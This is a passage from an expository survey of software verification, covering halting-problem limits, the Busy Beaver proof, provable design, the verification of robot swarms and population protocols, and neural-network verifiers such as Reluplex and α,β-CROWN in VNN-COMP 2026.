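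The checking theorem is especially weak evidence that programs are hard to verify. The program in its proof is a finite table, which always stops and whose whole behaviour can be read from its entries. All the difficulty is in the specification, which depends on whether other programs halt, and a lift controller, for example, does not have to determine that. Edmonds and Bryson add that almost all realistic applications need arithmetic, and that any language with basic arithmetic can express such difficult specifications. But such a language can also express ordinary ones. Hoare's specification for division uses arithmetic, and his twelve-line proof covers infinitely many inputs.

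Even for a specification as simple as "returns 0 for every input," Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that can check every program. To be sure of an answer, engineers have to restrict the programs as well as the specifications.

### Filling in a real halting table

A project that ended in 2024 filled in a table like the ones in the proof, covering Turing machines with five states and two symbols that start on a blank tape. There are nearly 17 trillion of these, but many behave identically or never use some of their states. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, report that this left 181,385,789 machines to examine, and that the collaboration proved in Coq whether each one halts. The slowest machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps, so any five-state machine that runs longer will never stop. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state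 case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state one.

No single method worked for all the machines. The contributors wrote many "deciders", programs that each recognise one kind of endless behaviour and answer "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown" (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025, *Turing machines deciders, part I*). Each machine went through a series of proof methods until one gave an answer. The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

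The next tables are much harder. Some six-state machines pose open problems that Blanchard and colleagues believe are mathematically hard. One 25-state machine halts only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. A 748-state machine halts only if ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory, contradicts itself. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove what the longest running time for 748 states is.

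So people do run into the limit that Edmonds and Bryson describe, even with surprisingly small programs. But the project had to deal with every machine of a given size, including the strangest, whereas engineers can choose which programs to write.

### Designing a program so that it can be proved

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist who works on provably safe AI, argues that engineers don't need to be able to verify software in general, because they can design their own systems so that they can be verified. For example, a programmer who can't prove that a loop ends can rewrite it. This is his reply to the common objection that the halting problem makes it impossible to verify software in general.

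The division program could use a loop that runs a fixed number of times, say x, and does nothing once r is below y. This would waste time, but the program would obviously stop. Some languages impose this kind of restriction, which is why lean-zip, written in Lean, needed its fuel counter. A language in which every program must halt cannot express every computation that halts, but those it leaves out are rarely useful.

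In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) repeat Dijkstra's advice to create the code and its proof together, and explain why building a program from separate parts helps. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. If finding one proof of length 2n means searching 2²ⁿ strings, finding two proofs of length n means searching only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million strings instead of about a trillion. Real provers don't search blindly, but they also benefit from small, separate goals.

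Melo and colleagues make a similar proposal for AI systems. They assume a function that judges whether an output is acceptable, and use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide, for every AI program, whether all its outputs would pass. They then suggest starting with components proved acceptable and combining them only in ways that preserve acceptability, which yields an unlimited number of systems that are acceptable by construction.

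One of their constructions runs the judging function on each output and replaces any rejected output with one known to pass. This works for any model that always halts, but the result is only as good as the judging function, and the replacement may be useless. The earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), warns that an agent may never halt even if its language model finishes every reply, because a program may keep calling the model until some goal is reached. It proposes a counter that forces the system to stop after a certain number of steps.

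### What the theorems still rule out

Language models are programs too, so none of them can settle every question about every program, however good they become at writing proofs. A program may be correct even if an AI prover fails to prove it, because the proof may be too hard for the prover to find, or there may be no proof from the axioms it uses.

Some researchers still draw a much stronger conclusion for advanced AI. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that strict containment would require simulating a system that can run any program on input as complex as the state of the world, which they consider infeasible in theory as well as in practice. Gumbau Mezquita claims that a system cannot be both truly general and verifiably safe. He accepts that exhaustive search can decide any single finite system. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in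 1950 that no procedure can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, and Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that nobody can certify safety across all possible hardware. This repeats the earlier mistake, because a particular statement can be true in every finite structure and have a short proof even though no procedure finds all such statements.

His more interesting argument is about systems that modify themselves. He proves that, under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the next modification will change its safety status. One condition is that the rule for making modifications turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Engineers could instead use a rule that installs a new version only if it comes with a checked proof that it is safe. That rule never makes a safe program unsafe, so the theorem does not apply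 to it. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as a sacrifice of generality, and he is partly right, since the rule would also reject safe improvements that nobody can prove safe. But a system can still become more capable through the improvements that pass.

For many real systems, the obstacle is the amount of computation required, not undecidability. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size, so it always halts. Melo and colleagues point out that one could in principle check it on every input. For inputs of L bits, that takes 2ᴸ checks. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives about 10²³⁶ possible images. Some methods avoid checking each input individually, but verifying even simple properties of common networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

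A proof can be practical even when a system has a huge number of states. The memory of a computer that runs seL4 can be in far more than 10²³⁶ states, and the kernel's proof covers them with invariants instead of listing them. But Klein and colleagues could find those invariants because people had designed the kernel for a purpose, kept it small, and changed it when the proof got stuck.

Omohundro's reply helps less when nobody designed the system in this way. Edmonds showed in 2004 that an evolutionary process could find GASP systems that perform simple tasks. Such a process selects plans for what they achieve, so a system that is easy to prove correct has no advantage. The same is true of most training of neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this point and expect that the powerful programs people eventually prove safe will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings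 look "far too messy" for easy verification.

A system found by search may still have a simple proof, and a search could reward provability as well as performance. Unless the search favors provable systems, its developers have no particular reason to expect a proof, and Edmonds and Bryson recommended relying on experiments instead.

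## Can self-organising systems be specified and verified?

Designers of a self-organising system program its parts but usually want the whole system to behave in a certain way. In a robot swarm, for example, each robot has a short radio range and follows a few simple rules. The designer wants the swarm to stay together, although no robot leads it or tracks where all the others are.

### Three robots that follow the rules

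Nembrini's "alpha" algorithm for robot swarms has three main rules:

- A robot normally drives straight ahead and keeps counting the robots within radio range.
- If it finds fewer than α of them, it assumes that it is leaving the swarm and turns round.
- When it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction, so that the swarm does not collapse in on itself.

Proving that one robot obeys such rules is an ordinary verification problem. In RoboStar's *alpha algorithm*, researchers at the University of York model a single robot and check its requirements, including some about timing. But Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) found in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* that three robots can all obey the rules and still lose one of the group.

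Suppose α is 1 and each robot moves on a grid and detects others in the eight squares around it. Robots A and B drive north in the same column, with B in front. Robot C starts beside A in the next column and faces south.

| Step | Row of A | Row of B | Row of C | Rows from C to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

After the first step, C is out of range, so it turns round and follows the others. A and B still detect each other, so neither turns. All three now drive north at the same speed, and C stays two rows behind A forever.

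Refinement worked for the division program because its specification concerned only variables that the program set. Here the requirement concerns the distances between robots, which no single robot controls. C follows its rules but can't repair the situation, because the other two would have to turn or slow down. The designer has to find local rules that together produce the global behaviour, and refinement offers no general way of finding them. Winfield, Sa and colleagues say it is very difficult to specify a swarm's behaviour in terms of what single robots do. They also think swarm robotics needs such specifications before it can be used outside the laboratory.

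### Treating behaviour as a hypothesis

Edmonds proposed that engineers treat self-organising systems the way natural scientists treat the world. His example was the evolved GASP systems mentioned in the previous section. This kind of evolutionary search tries many candidate systems on a task, keeps the best, and varies them to get new candidates. The person running it chooses the task but does not write the agents' plans, so nobody wholly designs the working system that results. Edmonds used only simple tasks, so his example shows that people can obtain systems this way, but not how reliable those systems would be in demanding work.

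Before anyone relies on the system, someone has to state a hypothesis about what it does and run experiments that could refute it. Edmonds and Bryson accept that a design, where there is one, suggests hypotheses, but they think engineers can be sure of the system's behaviour only by trying it. Edmonds wanted developers to extend open-source practice by annotating their code with such hypotheses and the conditions in which the system may be used. For alpha, a developer might write that in swarms of 40 robots, with α between 5 and 15, no robot loses contact for more than a minute. Someone planning a swarm of 400 would then see that nobody had tested that size.

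Such an annotation resembles a specification with an environment model, but the evidence for it is statistical. If the swarm fails in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent runs is about 5%, so 300 clean runs are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Similar evidence for a rate below one in a million requires about three million clean runs. Both conclusions apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

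Fromm, in *On Engineering and Emergence*, also thinks that engineers of such systems need the scientific method. He argues that finding simple local rules that produce a complex pattern is the same problem scientists face when they look for simple laws behind complex phenomena. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid. Nobody wrote a rule for gliders, but people who have studied them can build things out of them. Fromm thinks engineers need a formal statement of the goal as well as experiments, because without one there are far too many possible systems to try. He also expects predictions to be partial, so that engineers may learn which kinds of behaviour will occur, but not exactly when or where.

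Gershenson's *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems* defines the goal as raising a system's "satisfaction", a score between 0 and 1. Each element has its own satisfaction score, and friction occurs when a gain in one element's score lowers the others' by a larger amount. The designer looks for "mediators" that reduce friction, such as traffic lights and road rules, and then observes whether the system's satisfaction rises. How the system's score depends on its elements is usually unknown and may change as the system evolves, but engineers can estimate it, for example by removing an element and measuring the effect. Gershenson thinks precision matters little here if conflicts diminish and no new ones appear.

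This is a practical way to improve a system, but a score is a weak substitute for a requirement. If the system's satisfaction is the average over 100 drivers, it can reach 0.99 while one driver waits at a red light forever, an outcome that a specification can forbid.

Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, ask whether a valet-parking robot would notice a child left in the car, or a pet asleep underneath it, and what it would do then. Its makers have to convince customers and regulators before anyone has imagined many of the situations it will meet. Harel and colleagues would keep specification, but they want languages that can describe more of the world, along with better simulation. They say many of these problems would remain even if engineers solved all the open problems of machine learning. Unforeseen situations are as much a problem for Edmonds's method as for proof, because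 an experiment also covers only the conditions that someone thought to try.

### Checking every move of a small swarm

Dixon and colleagues used a model checker to examine every run of a small version of alpha, rather than testing a sample of runs. They checked whether each robot is connected infinitely often, where "connected" means having at least α neighbours. This property allows a robot to lose the swarm for a while, but not permanently. In temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, the property is "always, eventually, connected" for each robot.

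The grid wraps round, so a robot that drives off the top reappears at the bottom. On an n × n grid, a robot has n² positions, four directions and two modes, one for normal driving and one for trying to find the swarm again. This gives 8n² states for one robot and (8n²)ʳ for r robots, not counting any variables that track whose turn it is.

| Grid | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 40,000 | 8 million |
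| 6 × 6 | 82,944 | 24 million |
| 8 × 8 | 262,144 | 134 million |

Researchers usually test alpha in simulation with about 40 robots. By the same formula, 40 robots on an 8 × 8 grid would have about 2 × 10¹⁰⁸ states.

The result depended on how the model handled time. Dixon and colleagues first let the robots move at irregular speeds, because real robots have no common clock. The property failed even for two robots, and it also failed when the robots took turns. In one run with turns, both robots ended up driving south forever, just out of range of each other. When all the robots moved at once, the property held for two robots on every grid tried, from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, and the check took less than a second. For three robots, the property failed on both grids tried, in runs like the one in the first table.

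Dixon and colleagues unexpectedly decided that the simultaneous model was the right one. Real robots check their connections several times during each movement, so two robots that lose each other react at almost the same moment. In the irregular model, one robot could take hundreds of steps before the other moved. The argument is sensible, but they made it after seeing the failures, and choosing the simultaneous model changed the verdict for two robots from false to true.

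They openly describe working this way. When a check fails, a person examines the failing run, decides whether to repair the algorithm or the model, and runs the check again. In this case, the evidence for changing the model came from how real robots behave, so the proof depended on something much like Edmonds's experiments, with the model as the hypothesis.

The failure with three robots came from a real flaw in the algorithm, and it can occur whenever a robot or a group depends on a single link to the rest of the swarm. Dixon and colleagues reproduced it in a separate simulation, and it persisted when they doubled the radio range or raised α to 2. They also proved that a failing run of this kind carries over to every larger grid if it doesn't depend on the wrap-around. Nembrini already knew about the flaw and had designed a second algorithm, beta, to overcome it, so the model checking confirmed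 a known problem.

The specification itself has a gap, because a swarm can satisfy it even after splitting up. With α at 1, a swarm of four can split into two pairs that drive away from each other while every robot remains connected to its partner. Dixon and colleagues point this out and add that it doesn't affect swarms of two or three. For larger swarms, the property would have to require that the whole group be connected.

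Even that would not catch every failure. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) cites an example from Winfield and Nembrini in which one robot's wheels stopped turning while the rest of it worked normally. The robot kept answering its neighbours' messages and so anchored the swarm in place, and a swarm anchored this way can be useless even though it is fully connected.

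### A fourth robot

One way to check larger swarms is to skip equivalent states. If three robots all shift two squares east, the new state is equivalent to the old one because their relative positions are the same. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) therefore keeps one robot fixed at the origin, facing north, and describes the others relative to it. When the fixed robot would move north, the model moves all the others south instead. On an 8 × 8 grid, this merges up to 256 equivalent states into one, because the fixed robot could otherwise be in any of 64 positions and face any of four directions.

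With three robots on a 6 × 6 grid, the time for a check fell from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes, and the largest grid that could be checked rose from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16. Adding robots was much harder. With four robots, a full check did not finish within the five-day limit, although a check that restricted where the robots start found a failing run.

Antuña and colleagues also wrote their own model of alpha, with a different way of avoiding collisions. When two robots took turns on a 5 × 5 grid, the property was true in this model, but Dixon and colleagues had found it false in theirs. Antuña and colleagues believed their model was closer to how the algorithm was meant to work, but left open whether either model was incorrect. Both results can be right, because each applies only to the model that was checked.

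A grid is a large simplification, since real robots move continuously. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes models that combine continuous movement with discrete changes of behaviour. In one series of tests covering nine combinations of settings, a verification tool verified the models with one or two robots almost instantly, but with three robots it reached the 60-second time limit in all nine cases.

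### Proofs for any number of robots

Designers often do not know how many robots will be working at a given moment, so they can use parameterised verification to try to prove a property for every size of swarm at once. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that this problem is undecidable in general. A system of n parts can simulate the first n steps of any program, so a procedure that could always decide whether a property holds for every n would solve the halting problem.

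Some classes of system are easier to verify. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, assume that the robots are identical and each has finitely many states. Because the robots are interchangeable, the model needs to follow only one in detail to check a property that concerns each robot separately. For the others, it records only which states are occupied, not how many robots occupy each state.

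Suppose a robot can only be driving forward (F) or searching for the swarm (S). A thousand robots have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combined states, but only three possible sets of occupied states: {F}, {S} and {F, S}. When a robot goes from F to S, it may have been the last one in F, which leaves {S}, or others may remain there, which leaves {F, S}. The model doesn't include the number of robots in each state, so it allows both outcomes.

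Every run of a real swarm therefore corresponds to a run of this small model, so any property the model satisfies holds for every larger swarm. But the model also has runs that no finite swarm can produce, such as one in which robots leave F one after another forever, none returns, and F never becomes empty. A failed check may be due to such a run, so it does not prove that a real swarm violates the property. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore also give conditions under which a particular size is a "cutoff", meaning that checking a swarm of that size is enough to decide the property for all swarms.

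The computation required no longer depends on the number of robots, but it rises steeply with the complexity of each one. An alpha robot on a 5 × 5 grid has 200 combinations of position, direction and mode, which allow about 10⁶⁰ sets of occupied states, though a search would reach only some of them. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's version of alpha still has a finite grid that wraps round, and its robots all start in the same square. The method also can't prove a faulty algorithm correct. If A, B and C start in one square of a 5 × 5 grid with α at 1, and C alone goes south, they fail just as before, so no proof for all sizes is possible. Kouvaros and Lomuscio have also used model checking to find the proportion of faulty robots at which an alpha swarm stops meeting its specification.

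Population protocols, which Dana Angluin and colleagues introduced in 2004, are simpler still. The agents have no positions or identities. They interact only in pairs, and each meeting may change the states of both. Angluin's group imagined sensors on a flock of birds that should raise an alarm if at least five birds have a fever. One protocol gives every feverish bird the number 1 and every other bird 0. When two birds with numbers above 0 meet, one takes the sum and the other drops to 0. If the sum is 5 or more, both take 5 instead to signal an alarm. Any bird that meets a bird at 5 also takes 5.

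A short proof covers flocks of every size, as long as every pair of birds keeps meeting. Until the alarm is raised, the birds' numbers add up to the total number of feverish birds. If that total is four or fewer, no two birds' numbers can add up to 5, so a false alarm is impossible. If the total is five or more and no bird has reached 5, at least two birds must have numbers above 0. When two such birds meet, they either raise the alarm or reduce the count of birds with numbers above 0 by one. That count cannot fall forever, so two birds must eventually raise the alarm, and later meetings spread it to the whole flock. The proof establishes a global property from local rules, using an invariant and a decreasing quantity as in the division program.

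Javier Esparza and colleagues proved in 2015 that a computer can in principle decide whether any given population protocol is correct. They also showed that this problem is at least as hard as a well-known problem about Petri nets, another model of concurrent systems. Later work found that the time needed to solve the Petri net problem in the worst case grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. People can do better than this worst case with protocols they understand. *Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (2021) cites a 2009 paper by Deng and Monin on verifying population protocols in the proof assistant Coq, including protocols that recover from any starting state.

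### Probabilities, and checking during operation

Rouff and colleagues looked for formal methods suited to ANTS (Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm), a planned NASA mission that would send small swarms of spacecraft to the asteroid belt. According to Dixon and colleagues, Rouff's team compared many methods, selected four to use together, and concluded that such missions would need new methods. The team did not carry out a full verification.

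Requiring that something always happens is too strict for many swarms, because radios fail and searches depend partly on luck. A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely an outcome is over all runs of a model. Researchers have used one on robots that search for food, counting how many are resting or searching and ignoring where they are. In *Probabilistic Verification of an Ant-Based Swarming Algorithm*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt checked flying vehicles that use an ant-inspired method to look for a target. They offer the results as a complement to simulation and an aid to planning the swarm's deployment.

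The probabilities in such a model may become inaccurate once the system is in use. Radu Calinescu, Carlo Ghezzi and colleagues argued in 2012 that self-adapting software should therefore repeat the check while it runs. The system measures how its parts perform, updates the model with the results, and checks whether it still meets its requirements. If it doesn't, the system looks for a configuration that does.

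Suppose a robot must deliver a message with a probability of at least 99%. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, two attempts are enough. If interference lowers the rate to 70%, two attempts succeed only 91% of the time, and the robot needs four. Two attempts would have passed a check before deployment, and only a new check can show that they are no longer enough. The new result is only as accurate as the measurements behind it, and the model must be small enough to check before conditions change again. The designers must also choose in advance what the system measures and which configurations it may adopt.

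Paduraru and Stefanescu (2018), in *Adaptive virtual organisms*, make that last choice formally. Their networks of computing nodes can rearrange themselves, but only into shapes that fit a precisely defined pattern, such as a tree. The evidence that rearranging improves performance is experimental. In simulations of trees that collect items from moving sources, adaptable trees did better than fixed ones.

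### What the proofs had to leave out

The positive proofs described here are modest. Two alpha robots always regain contact if they move at the same time on a small grid that wraps around. A flock of any size raises the alarm correctly if its members are identical, never fail and keep meeting. Neither result covers 40 robots with worn wheels and unreliable radios in a real building, and engineers still depend on trials for such systems.

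Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings have advised designers to keep multi-agent systems small enough to design carefully, with no more than about ten simple agents and not too much communication. Edmonds and Bryson object that this rules out the open, changing environments in which people most need such systems. They acknowledge that a system that can cope with unforeseen circumstances can generally also behave in unforeseen ways. But a designer who restricts the agents until their behaviour is provable may remove the flexibility that was the reason for using a swarm. The flock's alarm still works when birds join before the count begins or meet in a different order, because the proof covers every flock size and every order of meetings. Some flexibility is therefore compatible with proof, if the designer knows in advance which kinds of change the system must tolerate.

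## How is a trained neural network verified, and how large a network?

Training a neural network is a form of adaptive tuning, but it usually stops at some point. The result is a fixed list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed sequence of simple operations that uses them to turn an input into an output. Nobody chose the weights for reasons that a proof could use, but the arithmetic is as definite as that of the division program. A verifier can therefore try to prove that, for every input in a given set, the network's output satisfies a given constraint.

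For a network that advises pilots, the set might be all positions of a nearby aircraft straight ahead, and the constraint might be that the network never advises flying on. For a network that labels images, researchers usually ask for local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image, with radius δ, if changing each pixel value by at most δ never changes the label. There are far too many altered images to test one by one, as with the black-and-white images counted earlier. The next section discusses whether local robustness is the right property.

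Most of the networks in this section are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

### A network with two units

Suppose a network has one input x, two units and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

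The task is to prove that y is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, but a verifier has to work from the formula.

The simplest method computes a range for each quantity. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second.

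A better method bounds each unit by a straight line in x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the line that joins its two ends, which is (x + 1)/2. In the same way, ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

because the two x terms cancel. This proves the property.

Splitting on the sign of x also proves that y is at most 1. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

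### Two cases for every unit

Splitting works for any ReLU network. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input and outputs 0 otherwise, so it is linear once the sign of its input is known. If the sign is known for every unit, the whole network is linear, and linear programming, a standard and fast method, can decide whether any input in that case violates the property.

Verification is made difficult by undecided units, which receive a positive number for some inputs in the set and a negative number for others. Each has two cases, so n of them have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many combinations are impossible (in the example, the two units cannot both receive a positive number), but the verifier has to determine which ones.

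No known method avoids this growth for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that the problem is NP-complete by turning a famously hard puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The network then computes, for this condition,

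1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))),

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all conditions. With k conditions, the sum can reach k only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that quickly answered every question about networks would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude those. One way is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0, which is true only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues printed an expression for this step that does not work because it allows x = 1/2. They also assumed without proof that a violating input can be written down briefly. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies such a bound, which an earlier proof had lacked, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows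 that the problem is already hard for networks with a single layer. The result therefore stands, but it describes the worst case and, like the theorems about halting, does not establish how hard it is to verify the networks people want to verify.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming, to handle ReLU units without splitting each one into its active and inactive cases. Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that makes the network violate the property being checked. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function, and corrects these mismatches one at a time.

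They demonstrate it on the equations of the two-unit network, asking whether y can be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1:

| Step | x | First unit: in | out | Second unit: in | out | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y, and one output with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repair the first unit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Set x to match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
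| Set the second unit's input to −x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

All the values are now consistent, so x = 0.5 is the answer, and Reluplex found it without splitting. On larger networks, it splits a unit only after five repairs have failed. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and Katz and colleagues often found that after it had split about 10% of the units, the ranges settled the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, this proves that no input violates the property.

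They tried it on a prototype for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can behave differently between the tested points.

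| Situation and property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
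| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 hours |

The two false properties led to different responses. The 35 networks that sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, and Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable, which meant the specification was wrong. The other false property exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which had also appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so any proof about the old network has to be redone for the new one.

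Local robustness was also slow to prove. At one of five test points, a proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and four hours for a radius of 0.1. Global robustness, which compares every pair of nearby inputs, requires two copies of the network side by side, and Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks. None of these proofs shows that two aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how the aircraft move.

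This was a large advance in 2017. Four general-purpose logic solvers and a commercial optimiser had four hours for each of eight simple problems about two of the networks. None of the logic solvers solved more than two, and the optimiser solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

### Bounds first, cases second

The leading tools now start from straight-line bounds like those in the worked example and split only where the bounds are too loose. One of them is α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois. It bounds each undecided unit with one line above the ReLU graph and one below, then combines these lines layer by layer into a single linear bound on the output.

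The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lower lines. If z can be positive or negative, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(z), so the tool can choose the slope. Suppose the goal is to show that y in the two-unit network never falls below 0. With slope 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, the lower bound on y is x, which can be −1. With equal slopes, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0, as required. In a large network, α,β-CROWN improves thousands of slopes a little at a time, using the same kind of gradient method that trains networks. This adaptive tuning inside the verifier is harmless because every permitted slope gives a valid bound, although badly tuned slopes give a weaker one.

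When the best bound is not good enough, the tool splits an undecided unit into its two cases and computes new bounds for each. The parameter β lets the tool use each case's assumption. Suppose the upper bound on some quantity is −x, which can be as high as 1. In the case where x is at least 0, the tool can add βx for any β ≥ 0, and the bound remains valid because βx is never negative there. With β = 1, the bound becomes 0. Once a case's bound is good enough, the tool closes the case without splitting it further. In a network with 300 undecided units, closing a case after 20 splits eliminates up to 2²⁸⁰ combinations. A graphics processor can process many cases in parallel.

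This is abstract interpretation, the technique behind the Airbus analyser Astrée, applied to networks. Each replacement may add outputs that the network cannot produce, but it must keep every output that the network can produce. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states this as the condition for soundness, meaning that if the enlarged set of outputs satisfies the property, the real network does too. If the enlarged set doesn't satisfy it, the result is inconclusive and the tool has to split further. For ReLU networks, enough splitting settles the question. In practice, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

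### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools every year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The organisers run each tool on cloud machines of equal cost. For each problem, a tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and can report that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is unknown. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

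The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found violations of 1,182. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Solved |
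|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min on average | 20 | 12 | 100% |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 100% |
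| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 80% |

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has improved greatly since 2017. Three tools settled every property within the time limit of just under two minutes, and α,β-CROWN typically needed around two seconds for a proof, though it ran on a graphics processor. Developers have also been able to tune their tools on these networks for years, so the tools might not do as well on new networks of the same size.

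The percentages depend heavily on the choice of problems. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the proposers removed every image that a simple bound could handle, so the tool would prove more than this share on ordinary images. Other problems were easy enough that SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries a quick attack and then one round of bounds, solved 46% of the full set. Many of the properties were false. For the sentence classifiers, which could screen questions to a chatbot, 662 of 1,080 properties were false, although the developers had trained the networks to resist exactly this kind of change.

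Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate gave 955, which its author blames largely on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, nnenum gave 58 and α,β-CROWN gave one. These totals combine false claims of proof with reported violations that failed when the organisers ran them. Only the false claims of proof are unsound in the strict sense, but both kinds of error matter to users who rely on the tool.

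The problems don't always expose a false proof. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The proposers had already removed the images for which they could find a violation, and no tool found one among the rest, so a program that always answered "holds" would have received the maximum score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, which is a reason to doubt its result here. Because false proofs can go undetected in this way, the competition also includes SoundnessBench, whose proposers hid violations where ordinary attacks rarely find them. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on SoundnessBench.

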